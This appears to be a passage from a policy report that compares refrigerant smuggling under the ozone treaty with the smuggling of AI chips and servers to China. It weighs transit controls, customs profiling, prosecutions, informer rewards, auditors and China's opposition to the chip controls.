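Import and export licences mostly don't cover goods that are only passing through a country. Smugglers of both CFCs and chips have used transit countries to hide where their goods were going. Stricter transit rules can expose a shipment that disappears on the way, but they do little about goods that reach their declared destination and are then re-exported, as in the largest chip cases. Smugglers can also switch to countries with weaker checks, as refrigerant smugglers repeatedly did, though this would be harder with thousands of servers than with cylinders of refrigerant.

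### How goods slip through in transit

Goods in transit usually don't count as imports, so nobody pays duty on them or needs a quota. Customs officers may put a numbered seal on the container's doors at the first port, and officers at the last port check that it is unbroken. The seal can show that nobody opened the container on the way, but not what was inside when it was sealed.

Free zones make rerouting harder to stop. These are areas, often beside a port, that customs law treats for some purposes as outside the country. Companies can store, repack and resell goods there, often with little record, so a shipment may leave with a new owner and a new description.

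Smugglers used transit seals and a free zone to get CFCs into India through Nepal, where the import tax was much lower. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, most of the CFCs passed through the free zone in Dubai. Brokers brought them into Indian ports under a transit declaration for Nepal, and Indian officers sealed the containers without inspecting them. Trucks took the containers to official border crossings, where officers broke the seals and looked inside. Smugglers then unloaded the cylinders in Nepal and carried them back into India in small lots.

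The agency's investigators watched this happen in 2001 in the border town of Birganj, where smugglers stored cylinders in warehouses and hid them in sacks for the crossing. Traders also pumped the gas from disposable 13.6-kilogram cylinders into the reusable 105-kilogram kind common in India. This made the smuggling harder to detect, because India had banned disposable cylinders and their appearance on the market had been one of the first signs of it.

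Smugglers are thought to have taken 880 tonnes into India this way, equal to 12 per cent of the country's annual consumption. That is about 65,000 small cylinders, or 120 a day for 18 months. An AI server in its crate weighs about as much as a dozen full cylinders, so a much smaller operation could move chips worth a great deal of money.

The transit papers correctly showed the gas going to Nepal, but the quantities were better evidence of smuggling, because Nepal declared far more imports than it could use. Even those imports were too small to supply the smugglers. If they moved 880 tonnes, as estimated, more than 500 tonnes must have entered Nepal without appearing in its import figures.

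In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the diversion also started only after a genuine delivery. As in Nepal, officers would have learned more by asking whether the buyer could use so much equipment than by checking the delivery.

Singapore was another hub for CFCs. It had banned their use at home, but brokers there still supplied markets in Asia, Africa, Europe and South America. Environmental Investigation Agency staff who visited in 2003 found minimal control over goods in transit, which sat in private warehouses instead of under customs supervision. Sending CFCs through such hubs hid their origin.

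Singapore's role in the chip trade is mostly on paper. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to figures from 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. The mismatch looks like Nepal's but has an innocent explanation, because multinational companies often handle their invoices in Singapore. Direct shipping also limits Singapore's customs officers, who could have visited a warehouse full of cylinders in 2003 but can't inspect a server that travels directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

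### The remedies of 2007

In 2006 Brack and colleagues gave the Montreal Protocol's parties a list of ways to monitor trade. These included agreeing on what "re-export" and "transhipment" meant, clarifying the status of free zones and, in the longer term, extending licensing to goods in transit. The next year the parties listed eight optional measures, in a text that UNEP publishes. One was to monitor goods in transit, including those in duty-free zones, for instance by giving each shipment a "unique consignment reference number".

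Such a number would work like a parcel's tracking code. The exporter's customs office would issue it, every customs office on the route would record it, and it would stay open until the destination confirmed arrival. If a shipment to Nepal was due within 60 days and its number was still open after 90, officials would know which container to look for and which office last recorded it. If a company split the shipment in a free zone, each part would need a new number linked to the old one.

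The number would have exposed the Florida fraud, because no country in Latin America would have confirmed receiving the gas. It would not have exposed the Nepal route, because the containers arrived and officers would have closed their numbers correctly. For chips, it would therefore help most against theft and diversion in transit. It would be more useful if it were also linked to the servers' serial numbers, since officials could then notice a server that reappeared in a second shipment, provided that smugglers had not removed or altered its label.

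Few governments adopted the idea. The Environmental Investigation Agency says the parties turned to other matters and left most of the recommendations unimplemented. UNEP's *Decisions on illegal trade* lists nine decisions up to 2007 and then none until 2022. In 2025, only about a quarter of licensing systems covered transit.

The European Union went further than most when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1005/2009* (2009) let the European Commission order extra monitoring of ozone-depleting substances in transit, in customs warehouses and in free zones, based on the risk of illegal trade. The EU's newer licences for these substances cover every customs procedure, including transit, according to WiseTech Academy's *The EU activates controls on ozone depleting substances in international trade*. The licences are reusable and have no quantity limit, so officials have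 to rely on the link between the licensing system and customs data to track how much is moving.

Even so, in 2023 the Environmental Investigation Agency named abuse of the EU's T1 procedure as one of the main ways of smuggling HFCs into the bloc. T1 lets foreign goods cross the EU before anyone has paid duty on them. The trader normally has to guarantee the duty and taxes that would be due if the goods went missing. This protects tax revenue, but the guarantee may be far smaller than the smuggler's profit.

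The problem would be worse with chips, because many countries charge no duty on computers. With a 10 per cent sales tax, the guarantee for a $550,000 server would be $55,000, while the mark-up in Shenzhen in November 2026 was about $2.5 million. Governments could demand a guarantee as large as the mark-up. Locking up $2.5 million for a month at 8 per cent interest would cost an honest trader about $17,000, roughly 3 per cent of the server's price. But governments would have to return the money when the server arrived, so the larger guarantee also would not stop anyone who shipped the server to China later.

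### What customs officers can see

Customs officers first need to tell from the paperwork which shipments are worth checking. Almost every country classifies goods by the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit product codes that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. HFC-134a shared an international code with many other chemicals until the 2022 edition gave the main HFCs their own codes. *Best practices in preventing and combatting illegal trade* (Terekhova, 2025) includes these codes among the tools available to ozone and customs officials. With separate codes, officials can count imports of each controlled gas and compare them with its quota, though a smuggler can still declare the wrong code.

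Customs codes don't separate restricted servers from ordinary ones. Code 8471.50 can cover both a basic web server and a machine with eight B300 chips. American exporters also use a control number that depends on performance (3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers containing them), but a customs officer in Malaysia may never see it. A worldwide code for AI servers would take years to agree on, and BIS changes its performance thresholds more often than the WCO revises its list. Countries can add their own digits more quickly, as Terekhova notes they may do for refrigeration equipment. A Malaysian code for servers with AI chips would at least show how many were arriving and leaving.

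If officers do open a crate, they can learn more from looking at a server than at a gas cylinder. UNEP has had to train officers around the world to use gas identifiers, but an AI server has large, distinctive processor modules that an officer could recognise from photographs, even with the labels replaced. An X-ray of a closed crate would probably show that it held servers, but not which chips were in them. Attestation would identify the chips, but only with the server running, and a B300 server can draw about 14 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary socket supplies.

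Most AI servers in transit are legal, so an officer who recognises the chips also needs to know whether there is a permit and who is supposed to have the server. For refrigerants, the Philippines solved a similar problem with a formal agreement between its environment and customs agencies that sets out who handles licensing, enforcement and reporting. Twelve Pacific island countries have written standard procedures for officers. A chip inspector would need the same kind of link to the national permit office, and preferably to the manufacturer, which can say who bought the chip with a given serial number.

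Customs services can't open every crate, so they use risk profiling to choose which ones to inspect, scoring shipments by features common in past smuggling. Suppose that 100,000 crates of computer equipment leave an airport each year, that 100 of them hold smuggled servers, and that officers have time to open 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find one on average. If a profile narrows the search to 5,000 crates that include 60 of the smuggled ones, and officers open 1,000 of those at random, they will find about 12.

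For chips, a profile could include a recently founded exporter, a freight company named as the customer and a route that doubles back towards China. The price per kilogram may be the hardest feature to disguise, because a 208-kilogram crate of "computer parts" worth $550,000 stands out. If the smuggler declares only $20,000, bank or insurance records may contradict the figure. Terekhova lists financial investigations and random checks alongside profiling. Random checks matter because smugglers learn to avoid the features that officers look for.

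Profiling works best when the data arrive before the goods. Carriers commonly send customs the names of the sender and recipient, the route, the weight and a description in advance, and the WCO's SAFE Framework sets common standards for this. Officers have days to study the data when goods travel by container ship, but a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong takes only about four hours, so Malaysian officers would have to stop a server before take-off. But customs services generally pay more attention to imports, which bring in revenue, than to exports.

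### What joint operations have caught

Smuggling routes cross several countries, so customs services sometimes agree to watch for the same goods over the same period and share what they find. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes the main joint operations up to 2022. Refindustry's *UNEP OzonAction highlights customs role in Montreal Protocol* (2026) describes the operation Demeter XI, whose results officials presented in February 2026.

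| Operation | Participants | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Sky-Hole Patching, 2006–09 | 21 countries | 796 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances |
| Sky-Hole Patching, 2010 | More than 80 countries | More than 7,500 cylinders |
| Demeter VIII, 2022 | 90 customs services | 1,239 cylinders (19 tonnes) in Poland alone |
| Demeter XI | 120 customs services | Misdeclared cylinders and badly documented cooling equipment |

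Participation has grown steadily, but the amounts seized are hard to compare. If the cylinders seized in 2010 were the usual size, they held about 102 tonnes. The earlier operation seized about eight times as much with a quarter as many countries, but it lasted about three years, and smugglers had less reason to trade in CFCs once developing countries stopped producing them.

Even the total amount seized is uncertain. Governments reported 559 cases of illegal trade to the Ozone Secretariat for 2002 to early 2023, covering about 1,781 tonnes. For about the same period, the Environmental Investigation Agency found public reports of 638 seizures totalling 5,866 tonnes. The first Sky-Hole operation alone would account for 45 per cent of the official total. The totals differ partly because governments were asked to report only fully proven cases, but many evidently did not report at all. A rise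 in official seizures could therefore mean only that more countries were reporting.

Seizures are more useful for showing how smugglers work. Officers who know that smugglers have been importing badly documented cooling equipment, for example, can check air conditioners as well as cylinders. Officials at a meeting in Vienna in April 2026 asked for more sharing of this kind of information, along with better data and digital tracking, according to Refindustry's *UNEP OzonAction Hosts Montreal Protocol Illegal Trade Dialogue* (2026). The WCO, Interpol, Europol and the EU's anti-fraud office attended.

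A joint operation against chip smuggling could begin with a list of missing servers' serial numbers and a month of extra export checks at airports in South-East Asia and Taiwan. But it would lack China's customs service, which helped to lead Demeter VIII and has no reason to help enforce an American restriction on Chinese companies.

### What Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan have done

Malaysia has the broadest transit rule of the three. Its July 2025 permit requirement is based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which has a catch-all clause for goods not on the country's control list. The government told traders to give at least 30 days' notice if they knew or had reason to suspect that such goods would be misused. Malaysia now has a kind of transit control for chips that most countries never adopted for CFCs.

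Singapore relies more on laws against deception. Wong said it will take "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to evade other countries' export controls or that break its own laws. In February 2025 the police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. They also investigated Alice Huang. She received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information and was banned from returning to Singapore. Her case shows how much such laws depend on proving that somebody lied. Under a permit rule, officials can start by asking to see the permit, although Malaysia's catch-all clause also depends partly on what the trader knew.

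Singapore lets American officials inspect companies there. In June 2025 BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed and examined how the company was using its equipment. American prosecutors have since alleged that chips were diverted in connection with the company. If they are right, either the inspection missed something or the diversion happened elsewhere or at another time. On 17 November 2026, the day after the new American rule became public, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access to US technology.

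Taiwan is a hub and also makes most of the chips. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export strategic high-technology goods to restricted destinations and buyers, and in 2025 the government added Huawei to its list of restricted companies. The Keelung indictment that EconoTimes describes shows that Taiwan is willing to prosecute. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China in that case would have sold for at least $220 million at the prices Shenzhen vendors were asking in November.

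### The five-country licence rule

The United States also tightened its own controls on 19 November 2026. The licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers exports and re-exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as transfers within those countries. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence to sell a server to another company in Malaysia.

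The exemption for American-owned buyers applies only if the seller reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster notes that some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules, and that the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The exemption spares large American cloud companies thousands of applications, but it may also attract smugglers. The Tampa property firm in one of the court cases was American. A similar firm could order servers for a supposed branch in Malaysia and claim the exemption. The seller's report would give BIS a record to check, but only after the sale.

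The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that BIS never explains why Brazil is on the list of countries. The newsletter's best guess is a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, Washington was probably worried about who would use the chips in Brazil rather than about someone shipping them on to China.

The rule also gives transit countries a reason to cooperate, which the ozone treaty largely failed to do for hubs like Dubai. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and will consider restricting imports from them, tightening their access to chips or blacklisting the people involved. Malaysia loses little when a server is shipped on to China, but it could lose a great deal if American suppliers stopped serving its data centres. BIS has not yet carried out these threats, and doing so would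 also hurt honest buyers.

### When one hub closes

Refrigerant smugglers have changed routes many times, most clearly in the HFC trade. Around 2018, most illegal HFCs entered the EU through Poland and Bulgaria. When those countries stepped up enforcement, Romania became an important entry point, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The earlier shift from Russian to Chinese CFCs is weaker evidence of rerouting, because Russian production had fallen for unrelated reasons.

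With so many countries leaving transit uncontrolled, smugglers had plenty of alternatives. If a quarter of countries cover transit and a smuggler can choose among three picked at random, the chance that at least one does not is:

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent

A smuggler who can reroute through any hub needs only one without transit controls. If four-fifths of countries had such controls, the chance that at least one hub lacked them would still be 49 per cent with three possible hubs and 89 per cent with ten.

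Chip smugglers have alternative routes too. The 50 small shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Only Malaysia is among the five countries in the new rule. BIS extended licensing to Vietnam, among other countries, in late 2023, but Vietnam still appears in trade records covering 2023 to 2025. India seems to be on neither list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which is far quicker than amending a treaty. But officials will usually act only after they have detected a new route.

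Some Chinese companies avoided smuggling hubs by renting chips abroad. The new threshold blocks some of these rentals, so demand may shift back towards smuggling.

Moving to a new hub still costs money, because the smuggler has to set up a company, rent a warehouse and find reliable people. If these expenses added $100,000 to the cost of each server, they would have exceeded the $85,000 mark-up of late 2025. But at a Shenzhen price of $3 million, they would lower the break-even seizure rate only from 82 to 78 per cent. The same transit controls could therefore stop most smuggling when chips are plentiful in China but hardly affect it when they are scarce.

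Large-scale chip smuggling also needs a buyer that looks able to use the chips. A dealer could store CFCs in almost any warehouse, but few countries have enough data centres and electricity to make a $1 billion server order believable, and most of the obvious candidates in South-East Asia now require licences. Closing those hubs could reduce the biggest diversions even if some of the trade moves elsewhere. It would do much less to stop the smuggling of single servers, which could go through almost any international airport.

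## What did prosecutions, taxes and informers achieve?

The US campaign against CFC smuggling convicted 119 people, and the illegal trade probably shrank while the campaign ran. Most of its targets lived in the United States, where they had bank accounts and houses and filed tax returns. Many of the people who organise and pay for chip smuggling are in China or Hong Kong, so American prosecutors mostly have to pursue the intermediaries who buy, store and ship the servers.

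### Operation Cool Breeze

The campaign began in Miami. Operation Cool Breeze brought together agents from US Customs, the EPA and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with Justice Department lawyers, according to the Department of Justice's *Miami Federal Grand Jury Indicts Four in Multi-Million Dollar "Freon" Excise Tax* (1996). In January 1995 a Miami grand jury indicted two people for smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12. The Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994, though the year seems wrong) describes this as the first known use of the Clean Air Act against CFC smugglers. *HFC Smuggling* (Welch, 2017) dates the first successful prosecution to July 1995, when a man pleaded guilty to illegally importing 8,400 containers.

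Customs officials in Miami had warned the Justice Department that smugglers were probably using other ports too. Rubin and Stucky, who both worked at the department, describe the search for those ports in *Fighting Black Markets and Oily Water*. Department lawyers compared customs data on CFC imports with the EPA's data on permitted imports and found the twelve areas with the most suspicious shipments. They then called investigators and prosecutors from those areas to a national meeting, which led to cases in six states and territories.

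A permanent task force followed, with members from most major US ports and from Canada. It met every three months to share leads and avoid duplicating work. A smuggler who agreed to cooperate in one case could give evidence in several. The FBI also took part in the national campaign.

### What the totals contain

The Environmental Investigation Agency credits the task force with 119 convictions and guilty pleas from 1998 to mid-2003, $40 million in fines, $30 million in restitution, 76 years of prison and 900 tonnes of seized CFCs. The 1998 starting date looks wrong, because the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Arrested for Smuggling Freon into U.S* (1999) had already reported 88 convictions since 1995, and the department's *Smugglers of Ozone Depleting CFCs Plead Guilty* (2002) reported 114. The 119 must therefore cover the whole campaign.

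| Counted up to | Defendants convicted | Total sentences | Fines and restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 88 | 48 years | $68 million |
| March 2002 | 114 | 56 years | $67 million |
| Mid-2003 | 119 | 76 years | $70 million |

The average sentence was less than eight months, and Rubin and Stucky note that the 76 years include home detention. A few long sentences make up much of the total. In 2002, three men in Connecticut who had used shell companies to smuggle 660 tons agreed to terms of roughly six to eight years each, which together would account for about a quarter of the 76 years. In California, one man who had helped smuggle CFC-12 from Mexico received six months in community confinement, and his partner received probation.

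The fines were even more concentrated. In 1997 a judge ordered one Florida company, Refrigeration U.S.A., to pay $37.4 million, according to the EPA's *Corporation Fined $37 Million in CFC Case* (1997). That was more than half of all the fines and restitution in the campaign. The company's chief financial officer went to prison for 30 days.

### The tax on CFCs

Congress began taxing CFCs in 1990 to encourage companies to switch to other chemicals. The tax started at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 in 1995. A 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12 cost about $250 that year, or $8.33 a pound, so tax made up almost two-thirds of the price. A smuggler who charged the market price and paid no tax could keep the amount of the tax.

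Suppose a smuggler bought the gas abroad for $2 a pound and sold it for $8.33. Ignoring other costs, the smuggler would break even if 76 per cent of the gas were seized. If the selling price had been lower by the full amount of the tax, it would have been $2.98, and the break-even seizure rate only 33 per cent. The tax therefore made smuggling much more attractive before the ban. After 1996, scarcity alone could keep the price high, and the Minnesota Daily reported black-market prices of $13 to $20 a pound.

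The tax did not apply to exported gas or to gas recycled in the United States. That made false export papers especially useful, because they let a smuggler avoid both the import limits and the tax, but they also exposed the smuggler to a charge of tax fraud. Refrigeration U.S.A. and three people were indicted in 1996 in a case involving more than 4,000 tons of CFC-12 and $22 million in unpaid tax. Prosecutors said the defendants had sent the EPA false shipping papers showing that the gas had left the country.

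Tax and money-laundering charges could also lead to much longer sentences than smuggling charges alone. Larry LeBlanc, who helped bring in 75 tons from Canada, was eligible for probation under the sentencing guidelines, and the judge had to depart from them to give him 15 months. Marc Harris, a financier in Panama, laundered more than $8 million for a group of CFC smugglers. According to the Department of Justice's *Defendant to Serve 17 Years in Prison for Smuggling Freon* (2004), a court sentenced him to 17 years for tax evasion and conspiracy, without any charge under the Clean Air Act.

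No equivalent tax applies to smuggled chips, though the 25 per cent tariff on some H200s comes close. An importer who avoided the tariff by promising to keep the chips in the United States, and then sent them to China, might face a customs-fraud charge as well as an export charge. Prosecutors can also look for undeclared income, as they did in Connecticut, where the three men had hidden more than $6 million from the IRS.

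### Europe's slower start

European authorities did not break up a major CFC ring until 1997. By then, O'Meara reports in *Europe's illegal trade in ozone-altering substances*, the United States had arrested scores of smugglers. A court convicted Taifun's director in 2001 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. At the prices the Environmental Investigation Agency quotes, the mark-up on Taifun's 650 tonnes of CFCs would have been about $21 million, so the fine was roughly 1 per cent of the mark-up.

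Penalties in Europe could still be low two decades later. In 2020 a representative of the HFC producer Koura estimated that one illegal shipment into the EU could earn €200,000, while the fine could be as little as €5,000. A fine that small would matter much less to a smuggler than losing the gas.

The EU also banned the sale and use of CFCs, with some exceptions, and the Environmental Investigation Agency expected the ban to reduce the black market substantially. In the United States, garages could go on using stockpiled and recycled CFC-12, so smugglers could hide new gas in the legal trade. Washington can't ban the use of Nvidia chips in China, so chip enforcement depends more heavily on catching the suppliers.

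### How much did policing reduce smuggling?

A consulting firm working for the EPA estimated that smugglers brought 15 to 30 million pounds of CFC-12 into the United States in 1994 and 1995, but only 5 to 10 million in the next two years. The firm attributed this drop of about two-thirds to aggressive law enforcement.

Seizures alone can't explain the decline in smuggling. By about 2003 officers had seized nearly two million pounds of CFCs by weight, at most 10 per cent of what the consultants thought had entered in 1994–97. That was too little to make the trade unprofitable. If policing reduced the trade, it probably did so by sending smugglers to prison, deterring others and making false papers harder to use.

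Demand probably fell too slowly to explain much of the drop. If owners scrapped 8 per cent of their older cars each year, demand would have fallen by only 15 per cent in two years. The ban should also have made smuggling more profitable, which makes policing a more likely explanation. But the drop may also have occurred partly because dealers could draw on legal stockpiles at first and Russia's surplus was shrinking. The EPA had also begun to require its approval for imports of used CFCs, which made it harder to pass off new CFCs as recycled.

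The size of the drop is uncertain. The officials estimated that 20 million pounds were smuggled in a single year, apparently 1996. That is twice the consultants' highest figure for 1996 and 1997 combined. It is also more than their highest yearly average for 1994–95, so if the officials were right, smuggling had not fallen by then.

Policing probably caused a good part of the decline in the late 1990s, but no one can say how much. Some of the trade also moved to developing countries with weaker enforcement. In 2003 an American industry group said that CFC smuggling was waning but warned that illegal imports of HCFCs might be rising (Mazurkiewicz, 2003, *Government On Lookout For Illegal HCFCs*).

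### The chip cases

The closest counterpart to the CFC task force is the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments set up in February 2023. It brings together prosecutors, the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and BIS agents to pursue illegal exports of advanced technology, including chips.

Prosecutors have brought most of the big chip-smuggling cases since 2025. These include Operation Gatekeeper, the Super Micro case and cases over alleged schemes involving Thailand, the Tampa property firm and Greg Lui. In March 2026, prosecutors charged six men within about three weeks, according to CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026).

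The maximum penalties for chip smuggling are heavier than they were for CFC smuggling. Deliberately breaking export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, and smuggling goods out of the country carries up to ten years. A first offence under the Clean Air Act carried up to five years. CFC smugglers served far less than five years on average, so the maximum is a poor guide to the sentences chip smugglers will get.

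Penalties over chipmaking equipment should be counted separately from those for chip smuggling. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending such equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the required licences. BIS could collect because Applied Materials is a large American company that needs to stay on good terms with the government. The case is weak evidence of whether BIS could collect a similar fine from a shell company that smuggled servers.

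### Money and staff for enforcement

The United States spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025, according to CyberScoop. That is more than double CNAS's figure of $55 million for BIS's enforcement budget, so the two may cover different years or activities. Even the larger sum would have bought only about 40 B300 servers in Shenzhen in November 2026, and it had to cover enforcement for all controlled goods, not just chips.

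Congress raised the agency's total budget from $191 million in 2025 to $235 million in 2026. The administration then requested $450 million for 2027, nearly double the 2026 budget. The $450 million would fund the whole agency, including the staff who process licences, so it is not directly comparable with the $122 million. New agents also need training before they can run complicated cases abroad.

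Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that BIS could get help sooner by borrowing staff. He calls the agency understaffed and too reactive, and proposes lending it about ten intelligence specialists to map smuggling routes and front companies every day, instead of only after a case has begun. A federal centre for coordinating export enforcement already exists, but he says it mostly keeps agencies from interfering with one another's cases.

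The CFC campaign supports looking for patterns before choosing targets. But the Justice Department found its twelve areas by comparing ordinary trade records, which prosecutors could show in court. Intelligence agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they learned about a smuggler, so investigators would often have to find separate evidence.

Chung also notes that the Commerce Department has to promote exports as well as restrict them. Political priorities can affect prosecutions too. Before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned in the CyberScoop commentary against dropping cases in return for trade concessions. Smugglers would have less to fear if they thought a trade deal might end their prosecution.

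### Paying informers

The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 without opposition. It would pay people who report illegal exports, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud. Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- An informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.
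- BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days.
- The law would protect informants' identities and forbid retaliation against them.
- Fines would pay for the rewards and the running of the programme, with no new money from Congress.

The bill then went to the House. By early December, support for tighter chip controls was growing in both parties. The annual defence bill offered a possible route into law, but it was unclear whether lawmakers would include the whistleblower programme in it.

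Large smuggling schemes are vulnerable to informers because they need many people. Someone has to order the servers, rent the warehouse, move the crates and, in the alleged Super Micro scheme, prepare thousands of dummies. If 20 people know about a scheme and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

A reward that doubled each person's chance to 10 per cent would raise the overall chance to 88 per cent. On a fine of $200 million, which CNAS thought possible in several cases, the informant would receive $20 million to $60 million.

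But the reward depends on what BIS collects. A warehouse worker who reports a Hong Kong shell company with no assets might get nothing, while an employee who reports a big server maker could receive a large reward. The programme would therefore work best against established companies with assets in the United States. It could also bring in more tips than BIS has the investigators to handle, and the deadlines would still apply.

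The US government also gave CFC buyers a reason to check where their gas came from. Customs could confiscate smuggled gas even after several resales, and prosecutors could charge anyone who had knowingly bought it. *Black Market CFCs/HCFCs and You* advised buyers to ask for a laboratory analysis and documents showing the gas's previous owners. Mazurkiewicz's article listed EPA and Customs telephone numbers for reporting violations.

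Chinese buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to do what Taifun's Belgian customer did, so investigators need honest people earlier in the supply chain. A data centre might report a seller that offers it suspiciously cheap servers, and a freight company might do the same if asked to remove labels. A cloud company that couldn't get enough chips would also have reason to report a rival that was buying far more than it could use.

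### Could private auditors help?

BIS could also accredit private auditors to inspect data centres. The January 2026 rule on the H200 already relies on independent laboratories to test chips before export. CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* proposes something similar for trade, with certified sellers and approved shipping companies that would have to tell BIS when a shipment did not arrive on time.

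Suppose a team of two inspectors can visit 45 data centres a year. BIS would need 22 teams to visit 1,000 sites in a year. If private auditors made the first visits and BIS repeated one in ten, it would need only two or three teams. The sites' owners or the exporters could pay for the private audits.

Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests a remedy. Researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

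BIS could use the same three rules for chips. Megaspeed, by contrast, chose the law firm that is due to count its chips. Random assignment would not help much if auditors inspected only once or announced their visits weeks ahead. An auditor employed by an American firm might still struggle to get into a foreign warehouse.

### Organisers beyond reach

The CFC campaign caught some people who had left the country. The EPA's *Freon Smuggler Pleads Guilty* (1996) reports that Bruce Burrell was extradited before he pleaded guilty that year to conspiring to import more than 19,000 cylinders. Harris had lived in Panama since 1989, but police arrested him in Nicaragua in 2003, nine years after the scheme ended. An indictment can therefore limit for many years where a smuggler dares to travel.

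Chinese exporters were much harder to reach. A Ningbo company offered undercover investigators illegal CFCs in 1997 and was still doing so in 2005. The United States has no extradition treaty with mainland China and suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020, so an organiser who stays in either place is unlikely to serve an American prison sentence.

Officials can punish some companies without arresting anyone. The US set up a task force on HFC smuggling in 2021, and in its first year the EPA cancelled import allowances equivalent to more than five million tonnes of carbon dioxide over suspected violations. BIS could likewise refuse licences to a data-centre company that had lost track of its chips. A refusal would hurt a company in Malaysia that needed more chips from American suppliers, but not a dealer in Shenzhen who never expected to get a licence.

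When organisers are beyond the reach of prosecutors, prosecution mainly raises the cost of hiring people who can be prosecuted. Suppose a broker in California faces a one-in-ten chance of five years in prison, and would want $1 million for each year served. The broker would ask for an extra $500,000. If the scheme smuggled only one B300 server, that would be far more than the $85,000 mark-up of late 2025, and about a fifth of the $2.5 million mark-up of November 2026. Spread over 100 servers, it would be only $5,000 each. The threat of prison may therefore drive out small smugglers while barely reducing the profits of a large scheme, unless larger schemes are more likely to be caught. They probably are, because more people know about them and any of those people might talk.

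## Can these tools work when the buyer's country rejects the controls?

The United States, Russia, India, Nepal and China had all joined the ozone treaty by the mid-1990s. China, where most diverted chips end up, never agreed to the chip controls and opposes them. This difference is probably the most serious objection to applying lessons from CFC smuggling to chips. Import licences, prior consent and customs raids need a willing government at the destination, so they won't work for chips in China. They can still work in the countries that chips pass through on the way, if those governments have a reason to use them.

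### China's position

On 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the use of one country's law to govern conduct abroad. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also reports that the ministry complained that Washington was interfering in trade between China and other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

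Five days earlier, a reporter had asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s despite the controls. The spokesperson said they were "not aware of the specific situation" and criticised the United States for suppressing Chinese institutions, but did not promise to look into the reports (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)).

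The trade in these chips appears to be lawful inside China. Gamers Nexus, whose journalists interviewed middlemen and users there, said "it's not an illegal market -- it's just a market." A smuggled server can still break Chinese law, because importers have to declare goods and pay tax, and Beijing decides which H200s may enter. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports, at first to steer companies away from buying them. Such checks could reduce smuggling, but only while Beijing would rather help Huawei than have the chips.

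### What held the ozone treaty together

China also stayed out of the ozone treaty at first. Neither China nor India signed it in 1987. Both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators and wanted to know who would pay for the CFC substitutes.

The parties responded in London in 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. They pledged $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries had equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, so neither group could outvote the other. Developing countries also had later deadlines for phasing out CFCs.

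The treaty also put pressure on countries that had not joined. Members could not import CFCs from them from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. Members also agreed to stop buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from these countries. Suppose a country saved $50 million a year in conversion costs by staying out, and earned $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators. Once members made up more than half of its export market, staying out would cost more than it saved. Each country that joined therefore gave the remaining non-members more reason to join.

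Finally, governments shared an interest in protecting the ozone layer. Ozone loss increases skin cancer in every country, and no government gained when another failed to control CFCs, even if some of its own companies did.

China could escape the ozone treaty's limits on trade with outsiders by joining the treaty, but there is no treaty it can join to end American restrictions on chips. Money would not do much to win its cooperation either. In 1990 China wanted help to do without CFCs. Now it wants either American chips or the machines to make its own, and the United States is trying to deny it the most advanced of both.

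### What Washington could offer transit countries

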